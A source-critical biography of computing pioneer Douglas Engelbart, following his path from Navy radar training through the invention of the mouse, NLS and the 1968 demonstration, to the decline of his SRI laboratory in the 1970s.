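# Douglas Engelbart: a professional biography

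## Radar, wind tunnels and a doctorate: 1944 to 1957

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American engineer who spent most of his working life trying to use computers to help people think through hard problems together. He is best known for the computer mouse, which he and the engineer Bill English developed at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in the 1960s, and for a 1968 demonstration in San Francisco of linked documents, on-screen editing and shared work over a video connection. He called his aim "augmentation", by which he meant combining tools, methods, language and training to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Honors came late, and for most of his career he had trouble getting funding for his work.

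### Radar school and a library on stilts

Engelbart grew up near Portland, Oregon. His father, who ran a radio repair shop, died when Engelbart was nine. The shop had little to do with Engelbart's interest in radar, which came from a high-school rumor about a Navy program where instructors took the textbooks out of vaults and searched students on their way out. He told this story in Stanford University's *Douglas Engelbart* (1986), an interview that is the fullest source for his early years. In 1942 he enrolled in electrical engineering at Oregon State College, partly to prepare for radar.

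Accounts differ on how Engelbart entered the Navy in 1944. *Military Service*, published by the Doug Engelbart Institute, which he founded with his daughter Christina, says he enlisted out of a sense of duty. In the Smithsonian Institution's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), Engelbart said that the government stopped deferring engineering students and drafted him at the end of his second year, and that he then took the Navy's test for radar trainees. His account is more specific, and he gave it more than once.

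The course lasted about a year and trained repairmen. Students learned how each set worked so that they could trace and fix faults, but not the mathematics or physics behind it. Technicians also looked after radio, sonar and teletype, but radar fascinated Engelbart. A trigger circuit sent out a pulse and started timers. When the echoes came back, other circuits cleaned them up and displayed them as shapes on a screen, where the operator turned a crank to move a marker and read off a distance. Most sets completed this cycle in a sixtieth of a second. Engelbart wrote to his brother after the war that almost as much went on in that time as in a factory all day.

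He finished training in July 1945 and sailed from San Francisco on 15 August. As the ship passed the city, the men on deck heard whistles and firecrackers, and then the loudspeaker announced that Japan had surrendered. They shouted for the captain to turn round. Engelbart remembered getting back almost exactly a year after he left. His daughter Christina Engelbart writes in *A Lifetime Pursuit* that he spent two years in the Philippines, but he was in the Navy for only two years altogether.

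On the way to his post near Manila, he waited on the island of Leyte for a transfer. The Red Cross kept a library there in a thatched hut on stilts, where he read "As We May Think" by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war. Bush argued that scientists were producing knowledge faster than anyone could find their way through it, and he proposed a desk, the "memex", that would store a person's books and papers on microfilm and show them on screens. Its user could permanently link any two items and so build named trails through the material.

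The evidence suggests only that Engelbart absorbed the idea in Bush's article and then half forgot it. The best evidence is a letter he wrote before he was famous, asking Bush for permission to quote the article in a report. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) said that the article had "probably influenced me quite basically", but that he had rediscovered it only about three years earlier and was startled to see how closely his own plans followed it. Susan Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, writes that the article inspired him to pursue a career developing tools for communication and knowledge. The five years after he read it make that hard to believe. He remembered being thrilled and telling people about it, but he also called himself a "naive drifter" at the time, and nothing he did on his return pointed toward a memex.

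### Ames and the winter of 1950–51

Back at Oregon State, he chose the electric power option over electronics because he already knew electronics and thought he should balance himself out. In his last year he gave a seminar talk on one of the early computers. He said it was "sort of interesting", but it did not strike him as a career.

After graduating in 1948, Engelbart took a job at the Ames laboratory in Mountain View, California, which belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA. Ames tested aircraft designs in wind tunnels, and his section handled electrical work. It wrote specifications for motors and controls, installed paging systems and built odd pieces of electronics on request. The tunnel motors ran to about 30,000 horsepower, and simply switching one on would have dimmed the lights along the whole peninsula. The laboratory had rooms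 full of human computers, each of them, in Engelbart's words, "an underpaid woman sitting there with a hand calculator".

He stayed two and a half years without minding that the work led nowhere. In December 1950 he got engaged. Driving to Ames, he tried to think of something at work to look forward to, first that day and then that week, but could not. He told the writer Howard Rheingold (1985) that a child of the Depression had three goals (an education, a steady job and a marriage) and that he had none left. He was twenty-five and estimated he had about five and a half million working minutes left.

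So he set about choosing a goal rather like an engineer solving a problem. He would maximize the good he did for mankind, subject to having enough money to live reasonably well. He reasoned that he could do more good by leading his own crusade than by joining someone else's. A crusade in economics or social reform would mean retraining at nearly twenty-six and competing with people who had started at eighteen. He thought it would be better to find one that used his engineering, although he doubted that more engineering was what the world most needed.

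Then he looked at how crusades fail. He had read about campaigns that rid a region of malaria, after which the population grew, the soil eroded and people starved. He thought that achieving a crusade's aim was unlikely to bring the intended benefit. A crusade was also unlikely to achieve its aim, because it had no product to sell and still had to raise money, recruit good people and persuade them to do unusual things.

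His argument changed when he noticed that they were low because the problems were too complex and the time for dealing with them was getting shorter. In a conference paper from the mid-1980s, printed with *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, he expressed this as a rough formula in which the difficulty of a problem for mankind is its complexity multiplied by its urgency. That product, he wrote, was growing faster than people's ability to cope. If so, anyone who improved that ability would help every other crusade at once.

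He soon pictured himself at a large cathode-ray screen covered with symbols, including new kinds of symbols, and controlling the machine with knobs, levers and switches. He also imagined colleagues at similar screens in other rooms, connected to the same computer and working on the same material. He assumed that people would develop new skills and new ways of thinking as they used such a system.

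Much of the hardware Engelbart imagined came from his experience with radar. He knew that electronics could turn an incoming signal into any shape on a screen, so a computer that could send its results to a card punch or a printer could send them to a display instead. He also knew that equipment could respond to a person at the controls, as radar did when operators turned cranks. He had a feel for how much a circuit could do in a fraction of a second. He had only read about computers, though, and did not know how they worked. He did not trace the idea of colleagues at linked screens, or of new methods of thinking, to the equipment he had serviced in the Navy. Those ideas seem to have come from the problem he had set himself.

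Nearly all of this detail comes from interviews Engelbart gave more than thirty years later, and his accounts differ on the timing. He said in one that the picture took half an hour to form and in another that it took a few days, and he placed the final commitment in February or March 1951. The accounts share the same outline, but he never quite resolved a difficulty in his reasoning. His objections to crusades, that they have no product, no natural source of revenue and no ready supply of recruits, all applied to the one he chose. The malaria objection applied too, since people who are better at solving problems can also cause larger ones.

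### Berkeley

Engelbart decided to go where people were building computers. Stanford and the University of California at Berkeley both accepted him, but Stanford had no computer project. At Berkeley, the electrical engineer Paul Morton was leading work on the California Digital Computer, or CALDIC. Engelbart heard Morton speak at an engineering society and approached him afterward. He started at Berkeley in 1951.

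CALDIC was a modest machine. Morton (1951), in *The California Digital Computer*, described it as it stood in September 1950, when it was only partly built. Students had done most of the work, with Navy research money. It would use about 1,300 vacuum tubes and store 10,000 ten-digit numbers on a rotating magnetic drum about 26 inches long. Morton expected it to average more than 50 operations a second, and he wanted operating it to be as much like calculating by hand as possible. The user would punch a problem and its data on paper tape, which the machine would read at the start. In general it would not consult its input again until the job was done, so the user could not steer the calculation while it ran.

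After only a few months on the project, Engelbart decided to concentrate on his courses, which he could afford to do with his remaining GI Bill money. While he was correcting drawings of a shift register, a row of storage cells in which each pulse moves every stored digit one place along, he suddenly understood how it worked, and computers lost their mystique for him. He heard that CALDIC ran only after he had left. The first working computer he saw, in about 1953, was a National Bureau of Standards machine at UCLA. He recalled that it broke down every fifteen minutes.

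Engelbart wanted to get a computer to handle symbols other than numbers. He got himself excused from advanced differential equations and took the philosophy department's courses in symbolic logic instead, where he was the only engineer. Benson Mates taught them with occasional help from Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians. Engelbart thought that if a machine could manipulate logical formulas, it could help a person with at least the formal part of reasoning. Morton considered this a waste of time, and the philosophers disliked seeing machinery brought into a pure subject. Engelbart also proposed connecting the computer to a keyboard so that it could teach people. Some psychologists liked the idea, but none of the engineers did. When he explained his ideas to students of English literature at parties, they excused themselves to refill their drinks.

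The engineers' reaction was understandable. Computers were few and unreliable, but astronomers and mathematicians badly wanted them because their alternative was those rooms of women with calculators. Giving one person a whole computer to type at would have looked like an odd use of it. Engelbart needed a thesis, though, and Berkeley would not accept one on interactive computing.

He found one in a trick he had noticed in the Philippines. A technician could tune a radar transmitter by holding a two-cent neon bulb near the antenna post, where the high-frequency field made the gas glow, and adjusting the set until the bulb was brightest. When Engelbart then detuned the transmitter, he saw that the bulb grew dimmer but stayed lit far below the level at which it had come on.

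A neon bulb can store one binary digit because the gas must break down into charged particles before it will carry a current, and starting this takes a higher voltage than keeping it going. At a voltage between the two levels, a dark bulb stays dark until something lights it, and then it stays lit. A row of such bulbs, with some means of passing each state to the next, makes a shift register. Other engineers already used neon in this way, with direct current and electrodes inside the bulb. Engelbart wanted to know whether a high-frequency field applied from outside would work better. He made small coils of bare glass tubing with two electrodes at one end to control what went in, and wires around the outside to do the shifting. A pattern of glowing and dark stretches moved along the tube.

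He built these over several months in a corner of a laboratory for microwave tubes, because a technician there could blow the glass. His supervisor, John Woodyard, knew about tubes but was "sort of bewildered" by the digital purpose, while Morton knew computers but not tubes. Engelbart saw no connection between the thesis and his larger aim, but he wanted the degree because he thought it would help him settle into the real research later. By 1986 he was no longer sure whether he had received it in 1955 or 1956. The earlier date is more likely, because the career summary in Invisible Revolution's *Practical Start* lists him teaching at Berkeley as an assistant professor in 1955–56. The work also produced eight patents, which the Doug Engelbart Institute's *U.S. Patents held by Douglas C. Engelbart* lists with filing dates from July 1955 to October 1958.

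### Looking for independence

Colleagues warned him that he would remain an acting assistant professor forever if he kept talking about interactive computers. He turned down the University of Washington, General Electric's research laboratory and RAND, the defense think tank. He told RAND that plenty of engineers were already going into missiles. He thought that if his gas-tube patents made enough money, he could stay in a university and work on what he liked, even without the department's approval.

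Hewlett-Packard, then a maker of electronic instruments, was interested in Engelbart, but new employees had to sign their ideas over to the company, and he had inventions he had not yet written down. David Packard resolved this in one conversation. Engelbart would own anything he disclosed in his first six months, with royalties if the company used it, and Hewlett-Packard would own anything after that. Engelbart accepted. He wanted the job as a way into computers, but he had assumed without checking that the company was going into digital technology. Partway home he began to wonder about this, stopped in Redwood City and telephoned Barney Oliver, the head of research, to ask. "Not a chance," said Oliver, and Engelbart withdrew.

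Engelbart next started his own company, Digital Techniques, in 1956. A patent attorney had offered to draw up the applications in return for a share of the new corporation, which they could later sell along with its patents. The money came from members of the Hale family, who owned stores in San Francisco; one of them was a friend of Engelbart's wife. The Hales had raised $12 million for a venture that needed $10 million and were looking for somewhere to invest the rest. Putting less than $100,000 into gas tubes was a small, tax-deductible gamble. The first of the Hales to see the equipment was most impressed by an ordinary computer module, though Engelbart tried to explain that he had borrowed it to show what standard equipment looked like.

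Two graduate students left Berkeley to join Engelbart, one of his former students followed, and the four of them built prototypes in the basement of a large rented house in north Oakland. The backers liked the idea of advertising signs with moving lights. Engelbart was uneasy about drifting away from computer parts, but transistors worried him more. An experimental transistor had cost $75 and might fail within hours. A year later the price was $30 and expected to fall to $10, and both the armed forces and industry were investing in the technology. In the spring of 1957 the backers wanted an outside opinion, and Engelbart suggested SRI, a contract research organization in Menlo Park. Its engineers visited the basement and reported that the work was interesting but that solid-state devices would be a better investment.

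That ended the funding but not quite the company, as Engelbart explained in the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987). The backers left on good terms, giving the partners some extra pay and the laboratory equipment, and the partners began to plan a business of their own. Three of them took consulting work, including a job on an overambitious data-processing system for the Marchant calculator company, to support a fourth who looked for products. They all met on Saturdays to discuss the plans. Engelbart found it exciting and slept badly. He came to see that a company would take all of his time and attention before it paid for anything else, and he did not think he was much of a manager. He talked it through with his wife at five o'clock one Sunday morning. As soon as the others were likely to be awake, he called to tell them he was pulling out, and they did not want to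 go on without him.

With the company closing, he wrote to Stanford offering to teach computer design and help set up a laboratory. Dean Joseph Pettit replied briefly and politely that Stanford was a small school aiming at the highest academic quality, that computing was a service activity, and that the university had no plans to add it to the engineering curriculum. Berkeley wanted him to run its computer program, which he expected to take up his time, and older colleagues there had told him that a junior professor who pursued an unpopular direction would probably be asked to leave within a few years. He applied to SRI, whose engineers had just advised his backers to give up, because at a contract research institute he would at least be free to ask almost anyone in the world for money.

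## Winning a laboratory at SRI: 1957 to 1968

SRI took more than three months to hire Engelbart. It was short of money in 1957, and its big project, a banking computer for the Bank of America, was winding down. The day after he arrived, people were talking about layoffs. Someone at SRI had warned him that it would not hire him if he talked about his ideas.

Engelbart had already given up on universities. In the Stanford Oral History Project's *Interview 2* (1987), he explained that he gave up on companies too, because he could not tell in advance which management would back him. SRI's divisions received no budget from above and were funded by research they sold to outside sponsors. A researcher with a contract could find a programmer or machinist within SRI, who charged the time to the project. Between projects, SRI paid that person from overhead. This suited Engelbart, who could not predict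 what staff he would need and did not have to promise anyone a permanent job.

Engelbart earned his standing at SRI through work on magnetic components. A ring of ferrite, called a core, can store a binary digit in the direction of its magnetization. Hewitt Crane's group at SRI was working on cores with extra small holes around the rim. Pulses of current could set a digit in one core and then pass it to the next without an amplifier, so a row of these cores made a shift register, the same kind of circuit that Engelbart had built from gas tubes. Before he met the group, a manager gave him its reports to read. He sketched an equivalent circuit and concluded that ordinary single-hole cores in two sizes would do the same job.

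Engelbart knew enough about patents by then to see that if he joined Crane's project first, the idea would belong to Crane's sponsor. He took the idea to the managers instead, and they were talking to lawyers before Crane's group heard of it. He always felt uneasy about this, though he and Crane became friends. Barnes counts a dozen patents in Engelbart's first two years at SRI, and Engelbart told the Smithsonian Institution that this work gave him enough credibility to ask for some support for his own plan.

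### Looking for allies

The first outside money came in 1959 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, where Harold Wooster ran a very small program. The grant covered about half of Engelbart's costs and none of SRI's overhead. By 1960 SRI was making up the difference, as Engelbart recalled in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. The grant paid for thinking but not for equipment. Wooster also supported a man who was simulating how gnats cluster, and colleagues asked Engelbart whether he realized what company he was in. A friend told him that he sounded "just like all the other charlatans" to people who did not know him well.

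Engelbart hoped to find common ground with an established field, and artificial intelligence looked promising. He approached the group around Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first programs that could prove theorems, and tried to talk with Newell. Engelbart told the Stanford Oral History Project that the group saw no point in building something special for people to use if machines were going to be smart enough. This is only his side of the conversation, told more than twenty-five years later. The objection is serious, but it depends on how soon such machines arrive and whether people would still need to understand their problems for themselves.

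Specialists in information retrieval were no more receptive. In 1960 Engelbart told the American Documentation Institute how personal use of computers would change their systems, and nobody responded. On a visit to a research center, one specialist grew angry with him for giving fancy names to what the specialist considered only information retrieval.

Engelbart found an explanation in a RAND report by J. L. Kennedy and G. H. Putt, who argued that each discipline trains its members in its own conceptual framework, and that people starting a new kind of research should work out a framework first. He stopped looking for allies and wrote his own framework, mostly alone. His colleagues at SRI found the drafts hard to follow and asked why he could not describe his problem and approach in one page, as others did.

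### The 1962 report

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart used "augmenting" to mean helping people understand or solve complex problems faster or better, or solve problems that had seemed insoluble.

Engelbart argued that nobody solves complex problems with native ability alone. People also depend on artifacts (tools for handling materials and symbols), language (which for him included the concepts people use to divide up the world), methods for organizing their work, and training in all three. He treated a person and these four aids as a single system that an engineer could redesign.

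His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could read typed lines and copy them into a new draft. Someone who can quickly assemble a draft from pieces of old ones can write down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. They can also keep files that used to be too much trouble to update, and adopt working methods that rely on them. One new tool could therefore change how a person did many other things, and a designer who considered only the tool would miss most of the benefit. Engelbart demonstrated the reverse by tying a brick to a pencil and having people write with it. He pointed out that if writing had always been that slow, books and academic work would have been very different.

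Engelbart wanted to begin with programmers because it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether a diplomat's plan does, and because the researchers would be writing programs themselves. Any tool that helped them program would help them build the next tool. He called this strategy bootstrapping. He proposed having four to six people work on getting better at the programming their own research required.

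Engelbart had previously recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects. Now he preferred to build something quick and rough, expecting any real improvement to be obvious. If none appeared after a year or so, he would take a more scientific approach. The plan's weakness was that the builders would judge their own tools, and what suited a full-time programmer might not suit anyone else.

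Engelbart listed artificial intelligence among the fields his research could borrow from, rather than treating it as a rival. He wrote that, in a sense, its development "has been going on for centuries", because a person equipped with language, tools and methods already shows more intelligence than one without them.

### Losing the project and getting it back

While he worked on the report, Engelbart also applied for money to build something. The National Institute of Mental Health sent a group of experts to see him, and he enjoyed the day. The agency then turned him down because the project needed advanced programming and Palo Alto was too far from the centers of computing to attract the staff.

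In late 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work closely together. Engelbart applied for funding at once. He thought Licklider could hardly refuse, given Licklider's public statements, and later heard that Licklider had doubted the project would succeed but felt obliged to fund it.

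The contract, worth a couple of hundred thousand dollars, began in early 1963. Engelbart's manager, Roy Amara, told him that John Wensley, an experienced programmer from England, would lead the project and hire the staff. Engelbart would have a new title and write proposals, and he could talk to the staff only when Amara was in the room. SRI had already passed him over for at least one review, and he gathered that Amara and his superior, Jerre Noe, were deciding whether to fire him, though the institute very rarely fired anyone. He thought of leaving for MIT. He later saw an old SRI memo about him with a note on the back: "My God, we shouldn't let this guy out of the Institute."

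This account comes entirely from Engelbart, who still found the events painful to talk about in 1987. The managers had some reason to worry, because SRI depended on its reputation with sponsors and they found his plans too vague to trust him with the money.

Engelbart had asked for a computer in his own laboratory, but Licklider required him to use the Q-32, a huge military computer in Santa Monica. Licklider was paying the System Development Corporation to convert it to time-sharing, which would let many people use it at once. The Q-32 ran in time-sharing mode for a couple of hours a day and kept crashing. The project's one programmer wrote his code in Menlo Park and traveled to Santa Monica to test it. Later that year the group connected to the Q-32 by telephone through a small Control Data 160A, which cost more than $100,000 and had less memory than an Apple II. Bootstrapping was impossible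 because nobody could do their daily work on such a system.

Engelbart also disagreed with Wensley about the design, which required users to type "DELETE WORD" in full to delete a word. Engelbart said the letters D and W would be enough, since the computer could immediately show how it had interpreted them. Wensley answered that people had tried abbreviations and they did not work.

After about a year of this, Engelbart got a call at home. The caller, evidently Licklider, said the work was so bad that his boss should fire him for funding it. Licklider offered enough money to support Engelbart and one or two others for the next year, and said they should have their own computer. SRI agreed, provided the computer was paid for out of the same money, which was not enough.

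Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA headquarters, saved the project. Engelbart had left his report with Taylor months earlier and did not know that Taylor was looking for funds. Taylor gave NASA's Langley Research Center money for its own computing work on condition that it pass an extra $80,000 to Engelbart. With Licklider's contribution, this was enough to restart the project under Engelbart's direction. Taylor later moved to ARPA and continued to support Engelbart from there.

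This history explains why the laboratory has more than one founding date. Invisible Revolution lists Engelbart as director of the Augmentation Research Center (ARC) from 1959. Engelbart (1978), in *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems*, wrote that he began planning the program in 1959 and began to gather a staff in 1963, when ARPA's funding started. The ARC name came later still, as in December 1968 he was calling the laboratory the Augmented Human Intellect Research Center.

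### The mouse

With his own machine, Engelbart could study how a person should point to something on a screen. NASA paid for the work. Bill English, who joined as lead hardware engineer in 1964, managed the tests. They compared the pointing devices then available on the group's only display workstation, including joysticks, a tablet device called the Grafacon, and a light pen, which the user holds up to the screen.

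Engelbart wanted to add one more pointing device, and in his old notes he found a description of one that would roll on the table. English built it. Web Development History's *The first web developer* reports English's account that he worked with SRI's machine shop to put a planimeter, an instrument for measuring shapes on paper, into a little box with two wheels set at right angles. When the user moved the box sideways, one wheel rolled and the other slid, and when the user moved it forward, the wheels switched roles. Each wheel controlled a voltage, which the computer converted into a position on the screen. Nobody could remember who first called the device a mouse.

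The group measured the average time people took to select a target with each device, counting the time spent correcting mistakes, and how often they missed. The mouse was the fastest, according to Card, English and Burr (1978), who later ran their own comparison. In a recollection that Ohio State University reproduces, Engelbart said that it "won in every category". The original paper, *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (English, Engelbart and Berman, 1967), was more cautious. It concluded that the choice of device did not depend on differences in speed and accuracy, and gave more weight to what else the user's hand had to do and how easily it could reach and take control of the device.

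Later experience supports them. For some months the group left all the devices attached to the workstation, and everyone chose the mouse. They also tried controlling the cursor with a knee or by nodding and turning the head, but some muscle always cramped.

Engelbart had the idea for the mouse, and English built it and managed the tests. SRI applied for the patent in 1967 and received it in 1970, with Engelbart as the only named inventor. He never received royalties. The Centre for Computing History's *Douglas Engelbart invents the mouse* quotes him as saying that SRI had no idea of the mouse's value and licensed it to Apple for "something like $40,000".

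### Working in NLS

The group called its software NLS, for "oN-Line System", to distinguish it from an off-line version that took its instructions from punched paper tape. By 1967 the group was using both versions to write its own reports. *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Rulifson, 1967), a report to NASA, states that nobody had to retype any word of the report once it had been entered. The group then moved to a time-shared computer of its own, an SDS 940, which ran about six consoles by the end of 1968.

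NLS stored text as separate "statements", each usually a heading or a paragraph, which the user could arrange in levels like an outline. In his *1968 Demo*, Engelbart showed how this worked with a shopping list whose items were in no useful order. He added a statement that said "produce" and moved "carrots" to the level below it, then "bananas", then "oranges" and "apples" together. The computer renumbered the statements. He could then hide the lower levels to see only the headings, or open one heading to see what was under it. A statement could also contain a link to another statement or another file. For example, when he pointed to the library on a map of his route home, NLS displayed a reminder about overdue books.

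Commands were short, as Engelbart had wanted in 1963. To delete a word, the user entered D and W, saw "delete word" appear on the screen, and pointed to the word with the mouse. The user could enter the letters with the left hand on a keyset, which had five keys to press singly or together, like chords. Engelbart said his young children had learned all 31 combinations in less than a week.

### The demonstration of 9 December 1968

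Visitors to the laboratory showed less interest than Engelbart had hoped, so he applied for a special session at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. The group's displays already used video. The computer drew its text on five-inch tubes at SRI, and a video camera in front of each tube sent the picture to a television monitor on someone's desk. For the session, the group could therefore mix computer text with live pictures of people, much as a television studio would.

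Engelbart sat on the stage with one camera on his face and another above his hands. Two leased microwave links carried video from Menlo Park, about thirty miles away, via antennas on a truck in the hills. A telephone line carried his commands back to the computer. A projector showed everything on a screen that he later described as 18 feet in one account and 20 in another. He later remembered renting the projector, but on the day he thanked a man at Ames, where he had once worked, for lending it. English sat at the back of the hall, choosing between four video signals and giving directions to Menlo Park over an intercom.

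The session lasted ninety minutes. After the shopping list, Don Andrews appeared from Menlo Park to show how the mouse worked. Jeff Rulifson, the lead programmer, moved through the code of NLS, which the group kept in NLS files. Then Bill Paxton joined Engelbart to show two people working on the same text. Paxton's face appeared in a corner of the screen, and he had his own marker for pointing, but at first only Engelbart could edit. "So my bug is more powerful than yours," Engelbart told him. He then handed over control to Paxton, who demonstrated a search by keywords until the telephone connection failed and they lost contact for a while.

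Engelbart later wrote that they had simply used NLS as it worked at the time. That seems true of the editing and linking, but not quite of the shared screen. He told the audience that the hardware for screen sharing was still a few months away and that people were helping to make the connections for the show.

About 17 people worked on the demonstration, and Engelbart gave English most of the credit for its success. The demonstration was a gamble with research money. Engelbart said his sponsors at ARPA and NASA effectively had to tell him "Don't tell me!", because they would all have been in trouble if it had failed.

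The audience gave them a standing ovation, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Charles Irby, an engineer who had come without knowing what to expect, found English afterward and offered to help. The following week, SRI's personnel department told him there were no openings. He refused to leave until English came to see him, and he got a job.

Engelbart thought everyone would now want to start augmenting, but they did not. Visitors still came to the laboratory and said "Wow". He told the Smithsonian Institution that they reacted as if they had watched someone strap on a machine and levitate, finding it very interesting but unrelated to their own future.

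## How the laboratory lost its staff and funding: 1969 to 1977

In April 1967, more than a year before the San Francisco demonstration, Engelbart took on a job that ARPA's other research contractors did not want. The agency planned to connect their computers in a network, which became the ARPANET, and needed someone to keep track of what each site offered and how to reach it. At a meeting in Ann Arbor, Michigan, Engelbart offered to run this Network Information Center (NIC) in his laboratory. Don Nielson, a former SRI researcher, suggests in SRI International's *A Heritage of Innovation* (2022) that the work did not sound enough like research to the other contractors, who also disliked sharing their machines with remote users. Nobody in Engelbart's group had a suitable background for the job.

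Engelbart had not been keen on the network at first. When Robert Taylor, by then at ARPA, raised the idea with him in 1966, he thought "Why would anyone want to do that?", according to Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002), the most detailed study of ARC's decline. He changed his mind when he saw that it would bring him users. "I realized there was a ready-made computer community," he said, as quoted in ibiblio's *Internet Pioneers*. Until then, only the programmers who built NLS had been bootstrapping with it. The ARPANET's users would also be computer professionals, but they had other work to do and lived all over the country. If they came to NLS to look something up, they might go on to write and plan together in it, but Engelbart's staff did not welcome the news.

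ARPA gave Engelbart no specific instructions about what services to provide. When he asked the other contractors what they wanted, some saw little need for the NIC, while others thought it should take the lead in setting conventions for the whole network.

On 29 October 1969 UCLA sent Engelbart's laboratory the first message between two computers on the ARPANET. The message was supposed to be "log", according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, but the system crashed after two letters. ARC soon used the network to help move NLS to a PDP-10, a model that accounted for nine of the network's 25 computers in April 1971. Its programmers wrote the new version on their old machine and sent it over the network to a PDP-10 in Utah for testing. The NIC went online late in 1971.

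### The Journal

In 1969 Engelbart's student David Evans described NLS as a "highly developed monologue support system". NLS helped people with their own files but did little for discussion among colleagues. The Journal, which Engelbart and Evans had been thinking about since 1966, was meant to fix this. When someone submitted a message or document, the system numbered it, stored it in a file that nobody could alter and notified its recipients. Anyone could later find it by number, author or keyword and link to it from a new item, so there was a permanent record of the discussion. The Journal grew to more than 30,000 entries in five years.

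Bardini and Friedewald slightly overstate the Journal's isolation when they write that it and its mail never had any exposure outside ARC. Lott (2013), in *SRI ARC Journal*, writes that anyone on the ARPANET with access to NLS could submit items, and that some outsiders did, including early working groups on the network's design. She also notes that NLS was complex and took a long time to learn.

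Other sites had simpler mail programs from 1971 that could send messages between computers. Journal users didn't need one because they all logged in to the same machine, which had little room for newcomers. In an internal memo that the Computer History Museum (2013) put online, ARC estimated that its computer could carry about 15 people on displays, or 30 on typewriter terminals, without overloading. Someone who only wanted to send a colleague a note had no reason to learn NLS and compete for a place on the machine.

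The Journal has been more useful to historians. When SRI sold NLS, the computer tapes went with it, but the NIC had kept printouts to answer questions when the system was down. Those printouts preserve the staff's arguments about the laboratory.

### Departures to Xerox PARC

According to Bardini and Friedewald, Bill English, Jeff Rulifson and other veterans left in 1970–71 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where Taylor, who knew everyone in the field, was recruiting. The dates are uncertain. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Jeff Rulifson papers* describes work at SRI up to 1973, much of it on a programming language for artificial intelligence, so Rulifson may have left Engelbart's project well before he left SRI. SRI International also lists Bill Duvall, Charles Irby, Bill Paxton and Don Wallace among those who left from about 1971, but Wallace was still writing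 memos at ARC in November 1973. Engelbart told the Smithsonian Institution that about fourteen people left in all, a few of them early and most in 1976.

The usual explanation is that the staff who left wanted personal computers and Engelbart did not. This is partly true. Some of his staff foresaw small machines that one person might afford, and they thought he was too attached to large time-shared ones. He preferred the large machines because NLS depended on people working in the same files. He objected to the Alto, the personal computer that PARC built in 1973, because "it wasn't shared stuff".

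But the first people to leave did not leave for better computers. Engelbart recalled that PARC had no computers when it opened, and that some of its researchers came to ARC to use NLS. Some of the former ARC staff at PARC wanted to run NLS on a network of minicomputers, but lost the argument to colleagues who preferred individual machines. The early departures fit better with SRI International's other explanation, that after the 1968 demonstration, improving NLS bit by bit was less exciting than starting something new.

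PARC's researchers also wanted the machine to make everything easy for the user, whereas Engelbart expected people to put in some training, as they do to ride a bicycle instead of a tricycle. He visited PARC a few times and did not feel welcome. On one visit, researchers there showed him their electronic mail as if it were new, though it did less than ARC's had done since 1970.

Bill English was probably the hardest person to replace. Engelbart said he had waved his hands and pointed without making much progress on the laboratory's early equipment, and that English made things work. The laboratory still grew to more than 40 people by 1972, and Engelbart hated the administrative work this brought. That year he appointed his first two assistant managers.

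### The discussion groups of 1972

Engelbart next turned to the human side of augmentation. He had attended encounter groups, where people talked frankly about themselves and one another, and felt they had helped him. In January 1972 he launched the Personal and Organizational Development Activity, or PODAC. It divided the staff into four "PODs", each with a mix of ages, sexes, jobs and lengths of service. Everyone had to attend a weekly meeting of at least two hours.

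The PODs talked about raising children, philosophies of life, hippies and the drug trade, as well as about Engelbart. The notes of one early meeting record complaints about unclear roles and goals, and an impression that "Doug goes off in a corner and hatches ideas" and then surprises everyone with them. In another POD, several people felt that ARC was turning from research into a service operation. After three months the groups reviewed the experiment and could not agree on whether it was working. Walter Bass, who chaired the committee in charge, wrote in July that "we don't know what the hell is going on."

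One POD had meanwhile brought in Gus Matzorkis, an organizational consultant. His report entered the Journal on 11 September 1972, and PODAC ended with it. Matzorkis found a mostly unacknowledged clash of personal values, more formality than a visitor would notice, and a habit of revisiting old decisions. He thought relations between Engelbart and everyone else set the tone more than such relations do in most workplaces.

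This is good evidence that Engelbart's leadership was a problem. The staff put their complaints in a record that he and all their colleagues could read, and an outsider came to much the same view. It is weaker evidence that his leadership caused the decline, because he had run the laboratory in its best years too. ARC's standing with other researchers had also fallen before PODAC began. Twelve days before the launch, Richard Watson, who was running the NIC, wrote that at a network meeting in Illinois he had found that "ARC and NIC were somewhat of a joke". People kept asking him why he had gone to work there.

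Some of the staff then turned to Erhard Seminars Training (EST), a self-improvement course Werner Erhard had started in San Francisco in October 1971. One POD began to "evaluate" it in May 1972. Bass took the course and reported that it was worth the $150 fee and had "a great deal in common with Augmentation Theory". Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for anyone who wanted to go, and he later sat on EST's board for a time.

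The memos end there. For what happened next, Bardini and Friedewald rely largely on *The Network Revolution* (1982), in which the computer scientist Jacques Vallée described a laboratory much like ARC in what he called a "composite, imaginary, fictionalized" account. In Vallée's story, the first employees to take the training press the managers to take it too. The new converts then turn on those who still refuse, until the refusals stop the campaign. Bardini and Friedewald interpret this using the French theorist René Girard's work on scapegoats and conclude that Engelbart became the final victim.

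Vallée stood by his story in a 1996 interview, and former staff remembered the episode vividly twenty years later. Some people had given up research and moved to communes, so the training evidently did upset the laboratory. Bardini and Friedewald argue that Vallée's exaggeration makes his book the best account of the episode, but this is hard to accept. The surviving memos do not document a campaign against anyone. Bardini and Friedewald add that researchers at PARC also took the course, including Robert Belleville, who had worked for Engelbart before he went to Xerox.

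### Research and service on one system

The memos of 1973 describe ARC's difficulty in doing research on NLS while other people depended on it. That February, Watson was planning a costly conversion of the software. In *NLS in NPS Conversion Planning Framework* (1973, Computer History Museum copy), he warned that the conversion would slow other development and would have to wait behind work for the NIC and for a new subscription service that ARC was preparing.

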